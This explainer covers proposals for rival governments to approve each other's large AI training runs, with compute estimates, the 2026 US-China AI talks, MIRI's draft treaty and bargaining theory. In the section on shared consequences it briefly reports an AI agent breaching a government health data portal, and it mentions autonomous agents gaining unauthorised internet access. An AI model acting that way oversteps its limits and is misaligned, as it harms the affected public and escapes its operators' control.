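# Joint approval of large AI training runs by rival developers or states

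## What does it mean for rivals to approve each other's AI training runs?

Joint approval of AI training runs is a proposed arrangement in which two rival governments or companies would each need the other's agreement before starting a very large training run. Supporters fear that such runs may produce systems their makers cannot control, or give one side a decisive military or economic lead. As of late November 2026, no governments or companies had publicly adopted such an arrangement. The evidence on whether it could work comes from draft agreements, game theory and joint bodies in other fields, such as commissions for shared rivers and fisheries.

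### Training runs and how large they are

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets or changes them. Thousands of chips process text or other data, repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with the data and adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computation strengthens behavior that scores well. "Training run" here includes these later stages, since they also change the parameters and can add a good deal of ability.

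The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Each addition or multiplication is one FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 21 followed by 24 zeros. It estimates that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 22 times as much. Its estimate for Grok 4, released that July, is about 5 × 10²⁶, and it listed that run as the largest known. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard for comparison, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. At that speed, one H100 would need about 16,000 years to train Grok 4.

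That record is almost certainly out of date. Epoch AI published it alongside an estimate that the largest known data centre was equal to 700,000 H100s, but its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, puts the largest at 1.5 million. Epoch also found that the computing work, or compute, used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, though it gave no figure for the largest single run. Extending that growth rate from Grok 4 gives roughly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for late 2026. Because this is an extrapolation rather than a measurement of a real model, the safest conclusion is that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁷ FLOP.

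Outsiders have to estimate how much compute a training run used because developers often don't publish the details. When Epoch AI had no hardware or data figures for a model, it estimated compute from the model's scores on standard tests. For models whose compute Epoch already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.

An error of that size matters when a rule uses a compute threshold, the number of FLOP above which a run must be reported or approved, or is banned. The European Union's AI Act sets one such threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. By about mid-2025, Epoch had found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above it, and another 22 that it thought were below but could not confidently rule out. Only two of the 33 had a numerical estimate above 10²⁶, and Epoch marked one of those, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, as speculative. A joint body would therefore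 have had dozens of runs to judge with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but perhaps only a handful with one of 10²⁶.

Compute thresholds also become outdated quickly. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data center of December 2025 could repeat a run of GPT-4's size more than twenty times a month. Compute is also only a rough guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 took less compute in its final run than the older GPT-4.5, although the total was probably higher counting the experiments beforehand. A rule that counts only the final run would miss those experiments.

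### Consent, and four things that resemble it

Suppose the United States and China set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and an American laboratory wants to do a run of 10²⁷. The laboratory is the applicant and submits its plan to China, the approver. The run may start only if China consents, so China can block it by refusing or by never answering. The veto is mutual because the United States becomes the approver when a Chinese laboratory submits a plan.

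The default outcome is what happens when the parties fail to agree, and in this example the default is that no training run goes ahead. The governments could have chosen the opposite default, under which a run goes ahead after sixty days unless the approver objects. China would still have a veto, but it would have to object openly and could no longer stop a run just by delaying.

A formal veto is a right under the rules to refuse a training run, and it is an effective veto only if refusal stops the run. Whether it does depends on the applicant's outside option, meaning what it can get by acting without consent, and on verification, meaning how each party checks that the other follows the rules. A formal veto doesn't reach an undeclared run, which is one above the threshold that was never submitted for approval.

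Several milder arrangements sound similar to joint approval, and news reports on AI diplomacy tend to confuse them. The simplest is notification, in which one side tells the other about a run or an accident and then does as it likes. The other side gains time to prepare or protest, but if it stays silent, the run goes ahead.

With a fixed cap, the parties agree once on a maximum size for training runs. Nobody judges individual runs after that, so a rival cannot block a run below the cap for bad reasons or allow a larger one that both sides would welcome. Caps can also be combined with consent. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, starts from a cap.

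A licence for a training run would come from the developer's own government, and rivals would have no vote. The US government already uses licences for chip exports and has allowed some sales to China under them, such as Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. Officials licensing training runs could still be strict about safety, but they may well want their own country's laboratory to win.

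Joint approval also differs from a promise to pause. A company can stop its own training, or a legislature can order it to. VOA reported that in November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. Whoever declares such a pause can end it without asking anyone abroad, a freedom the applicant gives up under joint approval.

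### Nobody shares the chips

The best-known bodies with mutual vetoes manage resources that the parties physically share. If a farmer on one side of a border pumps more water from an aquifer, the water level falls under the farms on the other side. Cod caught by one country can't be caught by another. Each party loses something measurable when the other takes too much, and neither can save the stock by its own restraint. It can therefore make sense for a party to accept a veto over its own wells or boats in return for the other side's restraint.

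A training run does not use up a resource that rivals share. SpaceXAI's data centre Colossus 2, in Memphis, could train models all year without taking an hour of computing time from Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Horinger is also much smaller, with about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The two countries do share the consequences. An AI agent, a program that acts on computers by itself, can break into systems in a country that had no part in building it. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Strategic effects also cross borders. A model that is better at finding security flaws changes the strategic position of every rival whose software has them, even if the model's owner never uses it.

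This difference changes the bargain in two ways. First, the applicant can often go ahead alone, because it has the chips, electricity and staff, and a refusal from abroad doesn't take them away. If it trains anyway, it gets the model and close to the whole value of the run, less any punishment that follows. By contrast, a country that overfishes in defiance of its partners ends up with fewer fish.

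The approver's motives change too, and it may refuse a safe run just to hold the applicant back. In a fishery, a spiteful refusal also hurts the side that refuses, since the partner can refuse in turn and both fleets stay in port. With training runs, the harm from retaliation depends on whether the approver has runs of its own waiting for consent, and a side that is behind may have few. The applicant also cannot easily show that a refusal was made in bad faith. The model does not exist yet when the application goes in, so nobody can test it to find out whether a stated safety concern is sincere or a pretext.

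There is good evidence that governments want to hold each other back. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that President Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race. On 16 November 2026, Washington tightened its rules on who may use some advanced chips and servers remotely, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A government that already restricts its rival's computing power would have an obvious use for a veto over that rival's training runs.

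Those same restrictions also weaken the contrast with water and fish. Chinese laboratories train partly on hardware that Washington can withhold, so an American applicant can go ahead alone more easily than a Chinese one. This gives the United States something like a veto, though an informal and incomplete one. The contrast is also weaker because not every shared resource binds both parties equally. A state upstream on a river can build a dam without its neighbour's help and keep most of the benefit, which puts it in much the same position as a developer with its own chips.

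### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

China and the United States, the two governments with the most at stake, started talking about AI in 2026. Their first exchange took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the exchange. President Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced the results.

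The Chinese version, published by the state news agency Xinhua in *Urgent* (2026), consists of a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House described both in nearly the same words, but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence". Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House left open what would count as an incident.

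The channel is an early form of notification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side warns the other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Such a warning would come after something had gone wrong. Neither government's announcement provides for advance notice of a planned training run.

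Bessent went a little further in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He added that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. Of everything the two governments have discussed, shared testing methods come closest to what an approver would need. But pre-release tests happen after most or all of the training, when the developer already has the model.

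Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, and the two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). Bessent afterwards described the most concrete commitment to CNBC, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, 2026). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contains this commitment, so it rests on one participant's account. It also covers only how armies use AI and would not limit what either government trains.

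None of these agreements gives either country a say over the other's training runs, and both governments' public positions make such an agreement seem unlikely. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Beijing wants more global governance, but through the United Nations. Its Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the talks with Washington and in the same answer asked for a central UN role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent has named subjects for later rounds that relate more closely to the dangers of training, including protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

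The two sides set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a panel covered by VOA that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows for now, because the United States is ahead and China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

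## What have proposals for joint approval specified, and how would a run pass through one?

Researchers' written proposals go much further than the two governments' talks have. The fullest draft comes from the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles of treaty text with commentary. The agreement combines a cap with consent and would begin with the United States and China. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Only a few paragraphs cover joint approval, which applies to smaller runs than most readers would guess.

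### One run, from report to finished model

Suppose an American laboratory wants to train a model that helps programmers, and estimates that the run will take 5 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand H100s would need about six days, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume in their examples. Before starting, the laboratory has to satisfy the Coalition Technical Body, a new international agency that would manage the thresholds and track AI chips. It also has to satisfy inspectors from both governments.

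Because the agreement is between countries, the US government has to report the run to the technical body. The report includes all the training code and data, and the FLOP estimate. The body's staff read the data under supervision, either at the training facility or through a secure system, and a log records what they open. They can ask for more documents. If the laboratory doesn't give them enough access, they can refuse the run for that reason alone.

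American and Chinese inspectors must then both be physically present at the facility. They check that the code uses only AI techniques on the technical body's whitelist. Both sides must approve in writing before training starts, and either may refuse or demand changes.

Article IV, which covers training, does not list acceptable grounds for refusal or set a deadline, so a Chinese inspector can block the run by not responding. Even a two-week wait would last longer than the run. The approver's government also learns a good deal about the run, because the technical body passes information about declared runs to Washington and Beijing. Inspectors can also remember what they read, although they may not take data or storage devices out of the building.

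Engineers often adjust a run while it is under way, for example when training becomes unstable. The technical body therefore approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the laboratory reports each one when making it. The agency can also ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. If the agency finds worrying abilities or behavior, it can order a pause in this run or a whole class of runs until it judges that they can safely continue.

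The approver has much less power once training begins. Before an American run starts, China can block it by itself. Afterwards, Article IV gives China's inspectors no right to withdraw their consent, and only the technical body can order a pause. Each member of the council that oversees the technical body can veto its decisions, so the text, read literally, would let the United States veto an order to pause an American run. Scher and colleagues may not have intended this, and negotiators could easily fix it.

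The draft treats undeclared runs more harshly. A party that discovers one must report and halt it, and only the technical body can let it resume. The draft also presumes that unauthorized development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, which matters because the penalties go as far as sanctions and military action.

Only the United States and China could veto each other's runs. A French company planning the same run would need approval from the same American and Chinese inspectors, but France would have no say over American or Chinese runs. The council could admit more members later, but Article IV names only inspectors from the United States and China. The American laboratory in the example also needs its own government's approval, so either Washington or Beijing could refuse the run.

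### The council above the inspectors

The Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China. It sets policy and the budget, approves inspections at short notice, and appoints the Director-General who runs the technical body. New decisions require consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

The second power affects more than individual runs, because either country can veto a change to the whitelist that the technical body maintains. If China vetoed the addition of a promising new training method, no American laboratory could use that method in a run large enough to need approval. China could block the method this way without refusing any particular application.

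Scher and colleagues made one exception for emergencies. When waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the limits on research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either member can block approval.

When governments disagree, the draft's defaults are therefore much more cautious for single runs than for the rules that decide which runs need approval. If the governments cannot agree about a run, it doesn't happen. But if the Director-General lowers a threshold in an emergency and the governments still disagree a month later, the old, higher threshold returns.

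Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a country that tires of refusals can withdraw with twelve months' notice, during which the council and the technical body may act to ensure that it can't go on to pursue superintelligence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommended four months for a similar agreement. He had in mind an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up, and four months is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Between signatories, though, shorter notice would weaken a veto, since a refused applicant could be free to train within a few months.

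### The largest runs never reach an inspector

Under the draft agreement, both countries must approve any training run between 10²² FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10²⁴ FLOP (the Strict Threshold). A laboratory can train below that range without telling anyone, and the agreement bans training above it.

Today's largest runs are far above both thresholds. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the Strict Threshold and 50,000 times the Monitored Threshold. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 21 times the Strict Threshold. By the paper's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. These included DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese laboratory, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

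The draft therefore offers less guidance on joint approval than its length suggests. American and Chinese inspectors would judge runs that Scher and colleagues already expect to be fairly safe. The inspectors would never have to consider whether China would let an American company do a frontier run, because the draft prohibits such runs in both countries from the start.

Carve-outs are the only exceptions to the ban. The technical body may authorize activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and may let them exceed the Strict Threshold under its oversight. Either council member can veto a carve-out too. For smaller runs, a carve-out can create a presumption that the technical body will approve, but it is unclear from the text whether the two governments' inspectors would have to follow that presumption.

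The ban starts lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for post-training, which here means fine-tuning and any other training of an existing model. This lower limit is aimed mainly at the many powerful models whose parameters anyone can download. Nobody can stop people from using those models, but a limit on post-training could stop people from making them much stronger. Both governments' inspectors would judge only post-training runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. A developer might try to split a large post-training run into several, each below 10²² FLOP, and Articles II and IV don't settle whether these would count together.

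Scher and colleagues chose the two main thresholds partly on the basis of what unmonitored chips could do. Their draft requires any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore do an undeclared run that should have been submitted to the inspectors, but would struggle to reach the higher threshold, where the ban begins.

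### How a fixed threshold wears away

A threshold in FLOP is a substitute for a limit on ability, used because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. But better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year.

If an ability takes C FLOP now, it will take C/3ᵗ after t years at that rate. A fixed threshold T will by then let through what would have taken T × 3ᵗ at the start. Applied to the Strict Threshold, the formula gives these figures:

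| Years after the start | FLOP needed for an ability that first took 10²⁴ | What a fixed limit of 10²⁴ is worth at the starting year's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 8.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 7.3 × 10²⁶ |

A model as capable as one that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fit under the Strict Threshold after about 5.7 years, since 3 to the power of 5.7 is roughly 500. A laboratory could then apply to the inspectors to train it. After just under ten years, the model would also fit under the Monitored Threshold, and the laboratory could train it without anyone's consent. At the same rate, the 21-fold gap between GPT-4's training compute and the Strict Threshold would have closed within three years of its release, by about the start of 2026.

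These dates are rough, because threefold is an average and progress can come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold on its own, which is close to two years of progress at the average rate. A jump of that size during the agreement would weaken the threshold before the council had discussed it.

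Continually lowering the thresholds to compensate would soon become impractical. To hold ability constant, both would have to fall threefold a year. After a little over four years, the ban would begin at 10²² FLOP and the approval requirement at 10²⁰ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower threshold in under two hours. The largest cluster allowed to run unmonitored would also have to shrink, from sixteen H100s to one in about two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so after another year or two the rule would cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

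This is why their agreement also restricts research into better training methods and has inspectors compare the code with a whitelist. If these measures cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the 500-fold gap would last about fifteen years instead of less than six. They are probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, since a new algorithm can fit in a notebook. But without them, the governments would have to keep lowering the thresholds. Either could veto each change, and the country that was better at developing algorithms would have a good reason to.

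Finke also argued that a compute limit, even one below what developers commonly use, does not pause AI development. He focused mainly on how such a limit should end, and found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommended a fixed initial period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for raising the limit. Under MIRI's rules, either council member could block an increase even after safety researchers had solved the original problem, and a country that was behind in AI might well prefer to keep the limit.

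### Other ways to decide

An earlier version from MIRI's team used a different decision rule. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Under its Article IV, a single international agency judged the runs, and a run counted as approved if the agency didn't reply within thirty days. The agency could extend that period as often as it liked, but a country could appeal against excessive delay. Carve-outs needed a two-thirds vote of the council, so no single member could block one unless the council was very small. The campaign group PauseAI also wants one international agency to approve large runs.

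The later draft gives the decision to the two governments because Scher and colleagues doubted that rivals would rely on a central agency. Each government would do its own checking and give up as little independence as possible. This seems closer to how Washington and Beijing behave. But the change also removed the deadline, so an applicant that could have complained about a slow agency under the earlier draft would now have to wait for its rival.

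Weighted voting is a way to limit obstruction without giving everyone a veto. The model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and its share could never fall below 50.5%, so it could block any decision. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes from other members, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans.

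Intelsat also had a deadlock rule that lowered the extra share to 8.5% for some of those decisions, including budgets and launches, after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so a united Europe could delay a launch for sixty days but couldn't block it. Members made most decisions unanimously, but they were allies building something together. The Soviet Union stayed outside and launched its own system in 1971.

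The research group Forethought later adapted this model to AI. Its draft treaty, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would create an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would need the project's approval for their own runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A run the size of Grok 4's would not need approval, but a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the size a simple extrapolation gives for late 2026, would.

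The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders, which include Britain, Japan and Germany, would hold 15% between them. Certain major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would take a two-thirds vote. Approving a member's training run isn't one of them, so it would take only a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. China could join, though not as a founder. Its laboratories would then need US consent for very large runs, but American laboratories wouldn't need China's. The note justifies these terms by arguing that the United States would probably reject anything less favorable, and concedes that the specifics are almost certainly wrong.

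Other proposals have no application process. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a moratorium on training advanced AI everywhere except at a single facility run by the consortium. Governments would have cloud companies block runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere else, and the threshold would be lowered as algorithms improved.

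With only one shared facility, member countries have to agree on what it should train instead of approving each other's runs. Hausenloy and colleagues gave no voting rule for that decision and set aside the question of whether governments would accept the plan. The plan has one clear advantage over MIRI's procedure. A country that withholds consent also delays a model it would have shared, so it would have much less reason to refuse just to hold a rival back.

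*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual runs, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization checks how countries oversee their airlines. A company would answer only to its own government, and the organization would check whether that government enforced the international standards. To give certification value, countries could refuse imports made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions and stop selling them specialized chips. This plan is easier to accept than joint approval because rivals couldn't block individual runs, but a country also couldn't stop a run it feared if the developer's country was certified.

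### Why MIRI's team wants a ban, and who would sign it

Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to act before training because nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe or can tell in advance which run will produce it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control everyone who might use it, which is harder and more intrusive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, that its inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could abuse the surveillance powers it would give them.

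They also wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. When Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published the proposal under the same title in July 2026, they still conceded in the abstract that the political will did not exist. They expect this to change once leaders understand the danger, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade them.

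If that expectation held and both governments shared the fear behind the draft, the agreement would rely mainly on its ban on large runs, and their inspectors would have little reason to obstruct small ones. If one or both did not share it, each could still block runs indefinitely without giving reasons. The draft has few protections against a country that does this to slow its competitor, because it was designed for two governments that both want AI development to stop.

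MIRI doesn't expect countries to adopt the whole agreement at once. Its summary describes one possible path. First, the two countries jointly promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each tracks its own chips. Next, they set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. They then negotiate verifiable limits. The incident channel that the US and China announced in September 2026 resembles these secure channels, but it doesn't include advance notice of training runs.

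## When does a mutual veto let a run go ahead, and when does it block everything?

Under MIRI's draft, either government could refuse a run without giving a reason, so which runs they approved would depend on what each expected to gain or lose. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help work out which runs those would be. A simple example starts with two equally strong parties whose vetoes are effective. Its numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

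### One run and one rival

The applicant expects its new model to be worth 10. The approver would gain 1 from spillovers, such as published research and cheaper software, but would lose 4 because the applicant would pull ahead. An accident could also hurt both countries, with an expected loss (damage times probability) of 2 each.

| | Applicant | Approver | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from the model | +10 | +1 | +11 |
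| Loss of position | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Expected accident cost | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Net result | +8 | −5 | +3 |

If a run would bring the applicant a gain of 8 and the approver a loss of 5, the approver will refuse, even though the two together would be 3 better off. The applicant can get the run to go ahead by paying the approver at least 5, to cover its loss, and at most 8, the applicant's whole gain. With a payment of 6, the applicant gains 2 overall and the approver gains 1.

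If the run is more dangerous, with an expected accident cost of 4 to each side, the applicant nets +6 and would still train if the decision were its own. But the approver nets −7, so the two together lose 1. The approver would need a payment of at least 7 to agree and the applicant can't offer more than 6, so the veto rightly stops the run. With the other numbers unchanged, the two lose overall once the accident cost passes 3.5 each, but an applicant deciding alone would go ahead until it reached 10. A veto combined with payments would stop runs with accident costs between 3.5 and 10.

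The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent* (in the chapter "The Rule of Unanimity") that requiring everyone's consent is the same as asking whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. This holds only if bargaining takes no time or resources, and most of the trouble with mutual vetoes arises because bargaining takes both.

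Governments probably wouldn't pay each other cash for approvals. Washington might instead license more chips for sale to China, or Beijing might relax export controls of its own. Compensating the approver with chips is awkward, though, because it can train with them and gain on the applicant. The approver needs at least 5 units of benefit to agree, and the applicant stands to gain 8, so the deal fails if the applicant loses more than 1.6 units for each unit the approver receives.

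The approver would have reason to refuse the first run even without rivalry. With no loss of position, it would still lose 1, because its loss of 2 from accident risk is larger than its gain from spillovers. With rivalry, the compensation it would need to consent rises from 1 to 5.

### Trading one run for another

The two sides can agree without payments if each has a run it wants to do. Suppose each side gains 8 from its own run and loses 5 from the other's. Neither would approve the other's run alone, but if they approve both together, each comes out 3 ahead. The example assumes that the accident costs of the two runs can be added together, and that both applications are ready at the same time.

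Often the two sides' runs won't be ready at the same time, so they will have to take turns. An approver that consents today loses 5 now and expects to gain 8 when its own turn comes. If it values a benefit in the next round at a fraction *d* of the same benefit today, consent is worthwhile when 8*d* is at least 5, which means *d* must be at least 0.625. The same condition applies if the turns continue indefinitely and a single refusal ends all later approvals.

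The fraction *d* reflects both patience and the chance that the arrangement will still exist next time. If a government values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's and thinks the arrangement has a 70% chance of surviving the year, *d* is 0.63, just above the 5/8 needed for it to consent. At 65%, it refuses. A longer wait also makes consent harder. If the approver's own run is two rounds away, *d*² has to reach 5/8, so *d* must be at least about 0.79.

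Taking turns has some support in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two competing AI companies that each choose how fast to develop. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. For some combinations of risk and patience, both firms earn more by taking turns at risky development than by staying at the threshold together, although they accept a risk of disaster that they could have avoided. Neither firm has a veto in this model, so it bears only indirectly on joint approval, but it shows that rivals can sometimes keep taking turns without anyone to enforce the arrangement.

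### When neither side knows the other's numbers

The analysis so far assumes that both sides know every number in the table. In practice, only the applicant knows how much it would gain from the model, and only the approver knows how much the run would hurt it, so each has a reason to mislead the other. If the applicant admits to a gain of 8, the approver will demand nearly 8, so the applicant will describe the run as fairly routine. If the approver admits to a harm of 5, the applicant will offer little more than 5, so the approver will exaggerate the harm, perhaps by citing safety fears it doesn't have.

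Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved how much damage this does. They considered a seller who owns one object and a buyer who may value it more. Under joint approval, the approver is the seller, the object is its consent, and the applicant is the buyer. Their theorem rests on several conditions:

- Each side knows its own value for the object but regards the other's as random and unrelated to its own.
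- Each value could lie anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap, so nobody knows beforehand whether a deal is worthwhile.
- Both sides care only about their average gain, with no extra dislike of risk.
- Either can walk away if it expects to lose, and no outsider contributes money.

Under these conditions, no procedure, whether haggling, sealed offers or arbitration, can approve every worthwhile deal and block all the others. Myerson and Satterthwaite could cover every procedure at once because any bargaining game has an equivalent in which both sides report their values honestly to a mediator. To make honesty worthwhile for both sides, the mediator must in effect let each keep the whole gain from the deal, which would take twice the gain the deal produces.

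Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simple procedure that shows the theorem at work. Each side submits a sealed price. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's demand, the deal goes through at the average of the two. Suppose that the approver's harm and the applicant's gain, both net of accident costs, could each be anything from 0 to 10 with equal likelihood. Their equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve by changing its own, has these rules:

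- The approver demands two-thirds of its harm plus 2.5.
- The applicant offers two-thirds of its gain plus 0.83.

In the original example, the approver's harm is 5 and the applicant's gain is 8. The approver demands 5.83, the applicant offers 6.17, and the run goes ahead at a price of 6. If the harm were 6, the approver would demand 6.5, more than the applicant's offer, and the run would be blocked even though the gain would exceed the harm by 2. In general, the applicant can buy consent only if its gain exceeds the harm by at least 2.5, a quarter of the range.

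The gain exceeds the harm in half of all cases, but by at least a quarter of the range in only 9/32 of them, or about 28%. The two sides therefore lose 44% of the runs worth doing. These are the runs where the gain exceeds the harm by the least, so the approved runs still yield about 84% of the total benefit that perfect bargaining would bring. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that for this example no other voluntary procedure yields more on average without money from an outside party.

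An outsider willing to lose money could fix the problem by contributing at least 1.67 per application, a sixth of the range. A profit-maximizing mediator would let a run go ahead only when the gain exceeded the harm by half the range, which happens in one case out of eight.

The other solutions change the conditions. If the two sides knew that the harm was between 4 and 6 and the gain between 7 and 9, the ranges would not overlap, so a fixed price of 6.5 would suit both in every case. Joint testing and shared data could narrow the ranges like this. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption that people value each additional unit of money equally. They found that fully efficient trade becomes possible if the parties' preferences don't depend too heavily on their private information. In a later version, they added that enough risk aversion can also make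 it possible. Governments that fear a catastrophe might be risk-averse enough, but nobody has measured whether they are.

A package deal can also remove the reason to lie. If the terms are fixed as "both runs or neither", exaggerating can't win better terms, so each side accepts when its gain from its own run is larger than its harm from the other's. But many good packages fail. If each side's gain and harm are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 10, both sides accept only a quarter of the time, although the package would benefit the two overall in half of all cases.

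Bargainers also reveal information through delay. A side that badly needs the deal gives in early, so each day it holds out suggests to the other side that it needs the deal less. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* describes an equilibrium in which information comes out gradually, and faster when bargainers lose more by waiting. The approver probably loses very little by waiting, since it keeps its position while the applicant's chips sit idle or do less valuable work. In the basic version of that model, the side that loses more from delay is at a disadvantage, but this doesn't hold for every distribution of possible gains.

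### What unanimity costs, and who else has a veto

Buchanan and Tullock divided the cost of any group decision into two parts. External costs are the harms that other people's actions impose on someone who did not agree to them. Decision-making costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement. They explained in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* that requiring unanimity reduces external costs to zero, because nobody will consent to an uncompensated harm. But it also maximizes decision-making costs.

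They saw less-than-unanimous voting as a sensible compromise for most groups. In some American towns, for example, 20% of nearby property owners could block an exception to the zoning rules. A builder therefore needed the consent of only 80%, and if one neighbor refused, could seek it from others. Two rivals cannot use this compromise, because any rule that requires fewer than both consents lets one side decide alone.

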